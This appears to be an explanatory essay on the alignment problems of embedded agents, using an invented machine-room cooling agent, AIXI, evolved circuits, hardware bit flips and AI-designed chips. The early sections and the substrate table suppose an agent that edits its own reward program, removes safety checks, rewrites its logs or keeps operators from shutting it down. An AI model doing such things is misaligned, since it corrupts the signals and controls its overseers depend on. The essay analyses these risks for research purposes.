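# Alignment problems of embedded agents that can act on their own physical substrate

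## What is an embedded agent, and what is its substrate?

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on. It is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it, and events in that environment can change it. Humans are embedded agents, and so is any computer program that makes decisions, because the program has to run on a machine. Most decision theory and machine learning use a simpler model, the dualistic agent, which is outside the world and only exchanges signals with it.

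The substrate of an embedded agent is everything physical that realises it: processor, memory, stored weights and code, power, sensors, actuators, and the channel that carries feedback about its performance. Since the substrate is part of the world, an agent that can act on the world may be able to act on its substrate. It might alter the signal that measures its success, rewrite the code that picks its actions, or keep people from switching it off. A dualistic model of the agent omits these possibilities, even though the physical system still allows them.

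### The standard loop

The usual model of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, divides everything into an agent and an environment that interact in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. One step later the environment returns the score, called the reward, and a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action based on its history.

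Suppose a learning agent manages the machine room it runs in. The room holds racks of liquid-cooled servers. Every five minutes the agent receives temperatures, coolant flow rates and power readings. It sets the coolant temperature, adjusts valves and cooling-tower fans, and decides which server runs which job. A small accounting program reads the electricity meter and the thermometers and computes the reward, which falls with every kilowatt-hour used and falls steeply when a rack overheats. The agent's neural network, its log of past readings and the accounting program are all stored on servers in that room. Human operators can override the agent or shut it down.

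The example is invented, but it closely resembles real systems. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that took readings from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres every five minutes, used neural networks to predict the effects of possible actions, and sent back those predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints. A local control system checked each instruction, and operators could leave AI control at any time. After some months the energy savings averaged about 30 percent. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooling agents, includes the same controls as the invented example, namely valves, coolant flow and cooling towers. Phaidra, a company that sells such agents, reports running them across a 100-megawatt cluster of AI chips, and NVIDIA (2026) uses AI agents in operating its own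 clusters. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment still lags behind the algorithms. The important difference between Google's system and the invented agent is that Google's sent its instructions from the cloud, while the invented agent runs on the hardware it cools.

What the agent tries to maximise is usually the expected discounted reward. Write $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The discounted sum is then

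$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Suppose that turning the cooling down gains the machine-room agent 10 points now, nothing at the next step, and a loss of 15 points at the third when a rack overheats. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the sum is $10 - 0.25 \times 15 = 6.25$, and turning the cooling down looks worthwhile. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is $10 - 0.81 \times 15 = -2.15$, and leaving the cooling alone, which scores zero, is better.

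A utility function is a more general way to state a goal. It assigns a number to each history or outcome based on how well it meets the agent's goal. Unlike a reward, which has to arrive through some channel, a utility function can depend on facts that the agent doesn't receive through any channel, such as whether the racks are in fact cool.

The literature has several definitions of alignment, and not all of them are compatible. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a common definition is that an AI's goals, values and behaviour match what its creators or operators intend. Scientists largely do not know what coherent goals today's leading systems have, if any, so much current research uses a shorter definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." The shorter definition is mostly sufficient for the machine-room agent. Its operators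 want cool servers and low bills, and the agent is aligned to the extent that it acts accordingly. In theoretical work, the agent often has an explicit utility function, so its goals are precisely defined as well.

In the textbook's model, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so the agent's boundary usually lies well inside the robot's or animal's body. A robot's motors and sensors fall outside the agent. So does the computation of the reward, even if it happens inside the robot, because it defines the agent's task and "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily." This assumption causes no problems for a program that learns checkers. In the machine room, it holds only if file permissions stop the agent from editing the accounting program, and they may not. If the agent can edit that program, it controls the computation that was supposed to define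 its task.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the difference between dualistic and embedded agents. Alexei, the dualistic agent, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Nothing in the game can affect him, so he never has to think about himself.

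Emmy is a robot inside the world she is trying to improve. She isn't given a function that maps each of her possible actions to an outcome. Her choice is itself a fact about the world, and since she will take only one action, it is hard to say what the "results" of the others would be. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways an agent like Emmy differs from one like Alexei.

An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. The machine-room agent nominally has both, since it receives readings and sets valves. But its computing warms the rack it runs on, so computing is also an action, and the heat can slow its processor or corrupt its memory without passing through the official input. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models the world as one large computation, like Conway's Game of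 Life, a grid in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its neighbours. The agent is a finite patch of that grid. The paper proves that the patch is equivalent to an ordinary agent in a partly observed environment if its input cells are the only outside cells that affect its internal state over some fixed number of steps. The machine-room agent violates this condition when heat corrupts its memory.

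Emmy is also smaller than her environment. Unlike Alexei, who can store complete hypotheses about his game, she cannot store a complete and accurate description of her world, because it would have to include her. More hardware does not help, since adding servers for the machine-room agent also adds to the machine room it has to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning can in principle outgrow a fixed environment, but that an environment containing the agent always has greater capacity than the agent.

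She can reason about herself and improve herself. To forecast tomorrow's heat, the machine-room agent has to predict its own behaviour, because the heat depends on which jobs it schedules. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a mathematical theory of this kind of self-prediction. Its "decoupled" agent, another name for a dualistic one, holds beliefs about an environment. Its embedded agent holds beliefs about a universe, meaning its own policy and the environment together, so it predicts its own actions as well as what it will perceive. The machine-room agent could also improve itself by retraining its own network, but its goals might not survive the retraining, a problem Alexei never faces.

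Finally, Emmy is made of the same kinds of parts as her environment. The machine-room agent's network is a file on a disk, and a badly written backup script can overwrite it like any other file. An agent's parts can also conflict with each other. Demski and Garrabrant worry in particular about an agent whose search for good plans produces a subsystem with aims of its own.

They warn against treating the four properties as separate. The agent can improve itself because it has parts to improve. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and copies make its input and output channels ill-defined. For example, if the operators run a second, identical machine-room agent as a backup, the first agent's decision is also evidence of what the second will do.

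### AIXI, the dualistic agent in one formula

Demski and Garrabrant take their precise version of Alexei from Marcus Hutter. Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line. Let $x_i$ stand for the observation $o_i$ and the reward $r_i$ of cycle $i$ taken together, and let $x_{1:m}$ and $a_{1:m}$ stand for everything the agent perceives and does from cycle 1 to cycle $m$. The line then becomes:

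$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big( \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i \Big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that represents one possible environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ halves with every extra bit, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum keeps only programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the observations $o_1$ to $o_m$ and rewards $r_1$ to $r_m$ under consideration. AIXI learns by excluding programs that contradict what it has already observed.

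The large brackets contain the total reward from the current cycle, $k$, to the last cycle of the agent's life, $m$. This version uses a fixed lifetime instead of a discount rate. The $\sum$ and $\max$ operators alternate. Each $\sum$ over an $x$ averages over what the environment might send back, and each $\max$ represents the assumption that AIXI will then choose the best next action given that response. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action with the highest expected total reward, which is the $a_k^{*}$ on the left.

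AIXI is a definition that cannot run on any computer, because its sum over all programs is uncomputable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. AIXI is dualistic by construction. It considers only computable environments, and because AIXI itself is uncomputable, none of them contains it.

### Bodies are beside the point

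Emmy is a robot, but being embedded is not the same as having a robot body. In his article, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot, such as Honda's ASIMO, with AIXI for a brain. It has a camera, a microphone, a loudspeaker and motors for its limbs, and its reward depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its body parts. The robot can reason about damage to its body, but it chooses actions by the formula above, in which a fall down the stairs cannot change how it computes its next action. The design is therefore dualistic, even though the robot itself, if anyone could build it, would be embedded.

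The machine-room agent has no limbs and never moves, but it is still embedded. Garriga Alonso (2019), in a talk also titled *Embedded Agency*, explains that a decision-making algorithm runs on something in the world, a brain or a computer, and that modifying that thing can change the algorithm. Every agent that physically exists is therefore embedded, whatever its designers assumed. "Dualistic" describes a model of an agent, and how much harm the model's omissions do depends on the case. They probably do none for a chess program on a locked-down server, but that changes as an agent gains access to the machinery it runs on.

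### The layers of a substrate

That access comes in layers, and for each layer it matters whether the agent can observe it, change it, or both.

| Layer | In the machine room | What observing it means | What changing it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback channel | The meter, the accounting program and the file that holds the reward | Learning how the score comes about | Editing the program or the file, so that the score no longer tracks energy use |
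| Sensors and actuators | Thermometers and flow meters; valves and fans | Noticing a drifting thermometer or a stuck valve | Recalibrating a thermometer, or cooling only the air around it |
| Memory | Logs of past readings and actions | Looking up what happened | Deleting or rewriting records, so that later decisions rest on a false past |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the neural network | Reading the file that holds them | Retraining or overwriting the network, which alters the policy while the code stays the same |
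| Code | The program that loads the network and sends commands | Reading the source, including any safety checks | Patching a bug, removing a check, or replacing the objective |
| Processor | The chips that run the program | Tracking their speed, temperature and errors | Moving to another server, or slowing the present one by overheating it |
| Power | The supply, the backup batteries and the breaker | Reading the load and the breaker's position | Cutting off its own rack, or keeping the breaker from opening |

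Theorists have moved these layers into the environment a few at a time. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) builds on the pair's earlier work, in which the environment could read and modify an agent's source code. The paper first defines a "space-embedded" agent, whose code and memory are in the environment. At each step, this agent proposes its next policy, and the environment determines which policy it gets. An unlimited computer outside the environment still does the agent's computation. The paper then defines a "space-time-embedded" agent, which has no outside computer. The environment does its computation, so the processor is inside too. This definition needs no separate limit on computation time, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The agent's actions can also improve or damage the device it runs on.

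The Game of Life provides an example of this result. The agent begins as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial design avoids them. Once the interaction starts, the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may blur or vanish, and the heart may drift away from the cells where it began.

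A layer can matter even if the agent can't change it on purpose. Operators can stop the machine-room agent from editing its own weights by denying it write access, but a technician could still load the wrong file, or the agent's own cooling decisions could cause a disk to fail on a hot afternoon.

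## How does a learner on physical hardware differ from an ordinary program?

An ordinary program, such as an accounting program, runs on chips that heat up, age and occasionally return a wrong result. Its programmer can ignore this because engineers have spent decades making hardware behave like a much simpler machine. A learner runs on the same hardware, but no programmer writes its behaviour line by line. An optimisation process selects the behaviour for scoring well, and it can score well by relying on physical effects that the simpler machine doesn't have.

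### How programmers get to ignore physics

An abstraction is a simplified description of a system that lets people use it without knowing its insides. Computers stack several of them.

The lowest layer of a computer is the transistor, whose current varies continuously with the voltage applied to it. A logic gate is a few transistors arranged so that the output is nearly always close to one of two voltages, which engineers read as 0 and 1. A gate takes a moment to switch between them. A clock, a regular electrical pulse, hides that delay by making each part of the chip wait until its neighbours have settled. The instruction set is the layer above the gates. It lists the operations a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Two processors with different circuits can share an instruction set and run the same program. The operating system then divides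 the processor's time and memory among programs, so that each can run as if it had the machine to itself. The programmer works above all these layers and can think about the program's subject, such as kilowatt-hours, instead of voltages.

These descriptions are accurate only because engineers build hardware to match them. Chip designers leave margins in voltage and timing, and memory makers add spare bits to catch errors. When the margins fail, a program can misbehave in ways that nobody could predict from its source code. Even formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, usually assumes that the hardware works correctly.

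*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) explains why human designers can't do without the layers. To design a circuit straight from physics, a person would have to handle the coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon at once. So designers break the circuit into parts, restrict how the parts may interact, and repeat this at the next level up. The restrictions make the circuit understandable. A search process doesn't require an understandable circuit, because it only builds candidates, measures the results and keeps the best. If stray capacitance between two wires raises the score, the search keeps the candidates that exploit it.

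This can happen only if the candidates are scored on real hardware and differ in ways that change its physical behavior. Searching for a good circuit on an actual chip, as Thompson did, meets both conditions, unlike searching for a good program in a simulator.

### A circuit that told two tones apart

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into it. The chip had a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the experiment used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits determined what the hundred cells did and how they connected.

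The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed no components off the chip and no clock, which would have made the task trivial by letting the circuit count ticks between changes in the input. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every millisecond or tenth of a millisecond. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals about 100,000 times longer than its parts' reaction time, and many people thought this couldn't be done.

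The search was a genetic algorithm, which breeds better candidates from the best of the previous batch. It began with 50 random strings. A desktop PC loaded each one onto the chip and played it ten half-second bursts of tone, five of each frequency in random order, while an analogue integrator added up the output voltage. Write $i_t$ for the integrator's reading after burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ for the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. The score was then

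$$\text{fitness} \propto \Big|\, k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \,\Big|$$

A circuit's score depends only on how much its average output differs between the tones, with larger differences scoring higher. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ differ by less than one percent, but Thompson needed them because, with both set to 1, a circuit that just passed its input through to its output got a small score from quirks in the measurement, and the search got stuck on such circuits.

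The top string of each generation survived unchanged. The other 49 came from highly ranked parents, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. The best circuit of the first generation output a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying the input. Around generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer." By generation 3,500, the behaviour looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

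Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. About half of the circuit had a path that could lead to the output. Next, a program froze cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each freeze that did no harm, which left 32 cells unfrozen. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. One cell's computed result went nowhere, and freezing it still degraded the circuit severely. Thompson guessed that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which a circuit diagram shows.

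The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip had stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and in that range the circuit worked perfectly, with room to spare between the two tones. Thompson put a 60-watt light bulb next to the chip to warm it to 43 °C, and opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening to cool it to 23.5 °C. In both cases the output for one of the tones began to flicker. The circuit's only time reference was the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

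To test how much the evolved circuits depended on particular silicon, Thompson moved the final population to a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best individual lost about 7 percent of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson expected trouble on a second, nominally identical chip but did not try one in this experiment. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the circuits could not rely on the peculiarities of any one chip. This is a sensible precaution, but it only covers the conditions that the experimenter thinks to vary.

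### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for a circuit design that made use of parts of the laboratory outside the circuit board. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect components through a matrix of electronic switches. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but Layzell supplied ten transistors and no capacitors.

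Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation could not guide the search. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was noise. The rest of the score depended on how close the frequency came to the target and how steady it stayed over 20 samples, taken 100 microseconds apart. Frequencies of 60 Hz or below earned no frequency credit, because a circuit might have picked up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

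Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency, but it remained unclear how they worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and those signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks served as the aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance needed for reception, at least 100 million ohms. The circuits were so sensitive that the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

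Layzell had earlier seen circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them stayed plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether or not the iron was on, but only if it set the switches in the original order.

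Layzell's mains-hum rule excluded one anticipated outside signal, but the search found another. Bird and Layzell go further and conclude that a simulation could practically never have produced the radio. Whoever writes a simulation decides beforehand which signals can reach the circuit, and nobody would have thought to include those from the office computers. In the terms of the previous section, the circuit had input and output channels beyond its official ones, and selection on a score was enough to bring them into use.

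Neither Thompson's circuit nor the radio had goals or a model of the world, so they can't show what an agent would choose to do. They also differ from today's neural networks, whose weights are digital numbers that give nearly the same behaviour on another chip of the same type. Training adjusts those numbers using gradients, which the training software computes from the network's mathematical description, and that description doesn't include stray capacitance. A trained network therefore probably depends much less on its particular chip than an evolved circuit does. But its actions can still have physical effects that feed into its score, much as code optimisers cheat their scoring in software, and its stored numbers can change by accident.

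### What a hardware fault does to a network

Memory chips occasionally lose a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. What happens next depends on which bit it was. Many networks store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which represents a number $x$ as

$$x = (-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-127} \times 1.m$$

Here $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ is an eight-bit exponent and $m$ is a seven-bit fraction. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) works through the effect of flipping each kind of bit. Flipping a fraction bit changes the number by at most half its size, and flipping the sign bit reverses the sign. Flipping bit $p$ of the exponent multiplies or divides the number by $2^{2^p}$, which is about $3 \times 10^{38}$ for the top bit, $p = 7$. Flipping that bit turns a weight of 0.5 into roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

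Networks tolerate small errors well, but in the language models that Ko and colleagues examined, one extreme value can spread from layer to layer and swamp everything else. They flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate results of three networks and measured accuracy over 100 trials at each error rate. At one flipped bit per billion, an image classifier was essentially unaffected, but every trial of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, fell to chance on a multiple-choice science test. They then flipped only the top exponent bit of numbers in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy collapsed in one trial in 100 at an average of 0.15 flips per trial, so a single unlucky flip can be enough to cause this.

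Data centres protect their memory better than this. Graphics processors typically store 16 check bits with every 256 bits of data, which is enough to repair any single flipped bit and detect most larger errors. During a 54-day training run of Llama 3 on 16,384 processors, Meta recorded 72 interruptions due to memory errors that the hardware could not correct, or one every 18 hours. Silent data corruption is harder to deal with, because a faulty chip returns a wrong result without alerting the operators. Meta attributed six interruptions in the same run to it, and Google estimated that it affected Gemini's training every week or two.

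In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent errors, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. At any single training step, the error in the gradient was small, about 5 percent of the gradient's size in the worst case. Over many steps, the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy ones, but the training loss, which engineers watch to check that learning is on track, was about the same on both. Fine-tuning mostly went normally on the faulty machines, but on some the loss suddenly spiked, and in a few cases the spike ruined the weights completely.

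I think the drift is the more worrying result for alignment, because it means two models can look equally good on the loss curve and still be different models.

The drift may not matter, since networks with different weights often behave alike, but the loss alone doesn't show whether these networks do. The size of an error also doesn't reliably predict how much harm it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) finds that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. Errors can also build up after training. A language model produces text one piece at a time and reads its own earlier output. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) points out that one wrong step can therefore affect all the later ones. The result may be gibberish, an abrupt failure or a gradual drift in meaning.

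Hardware faults also damage ordinary programs, but a specification defines what those programs should output. Operators can check a finished weights file against a stored copy, whereas no correct copy exists during training. This is why Ma and colleagues needed a matching healthy machine to compare with each faulty one.

The machine-room agent can affect how often its own hardware makes errors. Some defective chips make errors only at certain temperatures or workloads, and lowering a chip's supply voltage, a common way to save power, makes flipped bits more likely. An agent rewarded for saving electricity on its own servers could therefore cause more errors in its own weights without planning to modify itself.

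### AI systems that redesign hardware

Deliberate changes to hardware are now routine, though more people and programs are involved in making them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent of the same name that combines language models with an evolutionary search much like Thompson's. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automated evaluators run and score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more proposals. A human programmer supplies the instructions, the initial code and the evaluator, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

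Google has used it on three parts of its own infrastructure:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Measured effect | Who let the change through | Did it alter the machine it was running on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits | TPU designers, who checked that the circuit still worked correctly | No, the change went into a future chip |
| Code for multiplying large matrices during Gemini's training | 23 percent faster, cutting total training time by 1 percent | Google's engineers, who put it into production | No, but it sped up the training of later models |
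| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7 percent of worldwide computing capacity on average | Google's engineers, after tests in a simulator | Possibly, since the rule applies across the whole fleet |

The circuit change was modest, and standard chip-design software found the same saving independently. The scheduling rule is a short, readable formula. It only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has already identified as suitable for a job, so a bad ranking wastes capacity but can't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

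The matrix code most resembles the evolved circuits, because AlphaEvolve scored its candidates by their running time on real TPUs. A candidate could gain from any physical property of those chips that affects speed. But AlphaEvolve changed only how the code divides up the calculation and kept the mathematical operation the same, a restriction that Thompson's search did not have. According to Google DeepMind, the faster code also improved the training of the models that underlie AlphaEvolve itself.

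A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. One of its circuit designs, which chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive yet efficient, was built into the chips. Dean described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies." The agent also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data), a job that had previously taken people months.

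OpenAI has a similar arrangement with the chipmaker Broadcom. According to OpenAI, the two companies took nine months to bring Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, from initial design to tape-out, when a design goes to the factory. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work, though Tom's Hardware notes that it is unclear how much of the design AI did. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* reports that an engineering sample has already run one of OpenAI's models in the laboratory.

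Other agents handle the whole design on their own. In *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), an agent turned a 219-word description of a processor into complete, verified layouts in 12 hours, without human help. The processor is about as fast as a budget Intel chip from 2011. The agent still had trouble reasoning about architecture and timing, and it needed a very precise specification. Its successor, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), built an accelerator for AI models in 80 hours. In November, *ChipOmni* (2026) reported an agent that went from a written specification to the layout of a small system-on-chip with 224,181 logic cells, without human intervention after the start. The standard checks found no violations of the manufacturing rules.

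Agents perform worse on harder chip-design tasks. The best agent scored 16.6 percent on a difficult benchmark from Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. But agents have moved beyond reproducing standard designs. In *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, Downing (2026) reports a processor that achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture.

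In all these chip projects, the agent produces a design file. Someone must then pay a factory to make the chip, and manufacturing is slow and expensive enough that people have good reason to check the design first. Meanwhile, the agent keeps running on its old hardware. The cooling system that Gamble and Gao described works on a much shorter cycle. It adjusts live equipment every five minutes without approval for each action, but it runs on computers elsewhere. The machine-room agent would combine that short cycle with control over its own hardware. Changes to weights are different because they don't require a factory.

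### Robots that model and rebuild their bodies

Robots can change their own bodies while using them. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that had to work out its own shape. It moved its motors, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for models of its body that would explain the readings. It then chose its next movement to distinguish between the models that still fitted. Once it had a good model, it used that model to devise a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found a different gait. No one approved the new gait, but the researchers had built the procedure that produced it. The robot changed how it controlled its body but did not repair the leg.

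*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Lipson and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that physically change their own bodies. They are made of bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and join together by magnets. A robot can take in modules from its surroundings or from other robots and shed broken ones. In one demonstration, a tetrahedral robot added a module that worked like a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. The researchers designed the modules to fit together and set up the demonstrations, so the robot did not have to find usable parts among arbitrary scrap.

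A self-model of the 2006 kind covers a robot's legs and joints. The robot can use it to predict how a shortened leg will affect its walking, but the model doesn't include the computer that stores and runs it.

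## What happens when an agent's model of the world leaves out the agent?

AIXI's model of the world, like the four-legged robot's model of its body, leaves out the computer that runs the agent. The robot's designers could have added the computer to its model, but AIXI's omission follows from its definition.

AIXI evaluates a plan as if it will still be there at every later step, picking the best action. In its formula, the environment can change what the agent perceives but cannot overwrite the rule by which the agent chooses. Suppose the machine-room agent were AIXI and considered cutting the coolant to its own rack for an hour, then reopening the valve. It would evaluate the plan as if it were certain to reopen the valve on time, even though its processor might have failed by then.

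AIXI also can't consider the hypothesis that would correct this mistake, since none of its computable hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. This violates realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. The main guarantee for this kind of learner depends on that assumption. As *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) recounts, Ray Solomonoff proved that a predictor that weighs all computable hypotheses by simplicity will converge to the true probabilities, provided that those probabilities are computable. The theorem no longer applies if an uncomputable agent such as AIXI produces part of the data. The predictions may still be good, but nobody has proved that they will be.

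Limiting the agent to finite computation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a predictor considers only short programs that take at most a million steps per turn. It has to run many of them to compare them, so it takes more than a million steps itself, and simulating any world that contains it takes even longer. As Soares points out, this predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the predictor's own running time rises too.

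### The anvil problem

The best-known objection to AIXI comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *Anvil Problem*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI and its computable variant, AIXItl, "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens. They can't model an outside event that changes their own computation, so they treat a falling anvil as just another observation. Similarly, an agent in the machine room might open the breaker on its own rack. It could do this simply to save electricity, without any curiosity about the result.

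*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that AIXItl wouldn't recognise what dramatic damage would do to it, even if it could observe its own hardware. In the example, a scanner sweeps over AIXItl's transistors and writes the state of each one, 0 or 1, to the agent's input. The agent could then build a detailed and accurate model of its circuits, but the readings would only be more input to predict. It has no hypothesis in which its own predicting depends on those transistors.

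Readers of the essay suggested harder cases. One proposed running a single AIXI on machines in several cities, so that if it lost one machine, it could learn that it can no longer see or act in that city. Another argued that an AIXI that watched its twin being destroyed would learn nothing about its own death, because its own input would continue and the destruction would be just another observation. A third reader replied by proposing to put several AIXItls in a room with cameras and mirrors, wire them to read each other's inputs, and drop an anvil on one of them. The survivors might then infer that they are computed in the same way as the broken machine and should avoid anvils. In the same discussion, Bensinger made the more general point that all of a dualistic agent's hypotheses are about possible causes of its own internal states, so it can't directly represent a world that doesn't include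 it.

The case of several cities seems the most favourable to AIXI. It resembles a data centre, where a program can lose one server and continue on others. An agent could learn a good deal about damage this way, but it would have to extrapolate from losing some of its machines to losing all of them. Losing all of them is different in kind, because no agent is left to observe anything afterwards.

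An agent's hardware can also affect its reward without being damaged. Soares describes a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires a very long calculation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The result therefore depends on how the agent computes its choice as well as on the choice itself. The standard framework can't represent this because it defines an environment only by how the environment responds to actions.

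*Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, an essay defending the theory, dismisses such cases as far-fetched. That is probably fair for most software, which runs the same whatever its processor's temperature. The dismissal is less convincing for the machine-room agent, because its job is to control heat that it partly produces.

The essay's more general defence is that humans survived despite believing for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies. Evolution seems to have made up for the mistake with pain, and engineers could likewise give a robot sensors that lower its reward before it comes to serious harm. One of Bensinger's readers added that young children would make fatal anvil-type mistakes if their parents didn't watch them. On this view, the theory has a gap, but training and supervision can cover it. The weakness is that designers have to know beforehand which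 kinds of damage to make painful, since a pain signal for overheating would not stop an agent from loading the wrong file over its own weights.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI does have one way to represent its own end. Some of the programs in its mixture produce a few percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward) and then run forever without producing another. No general procedure can find and remove all such programs, so AIXI has to keep them. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If $h$ is the history so far and $a$ the next action, the chance of death at this step is

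$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

where $\nu(e \mid h,a)$ is the probability of percept $e$. Suppose that after some action the machine-room agent gives probability 0.6 to a reading that says the rack is cool and 0.3 to one that says it is hot. The remaining 0.1 is its estimate of the chance that it never receives another reading.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected reward treats this kind of death, in which its percepts stop, exactly like an inescapable state where every reward is zero. Nobody has to program the zero, because the value formula multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it, and the probability of receiving any reward after death is zero.

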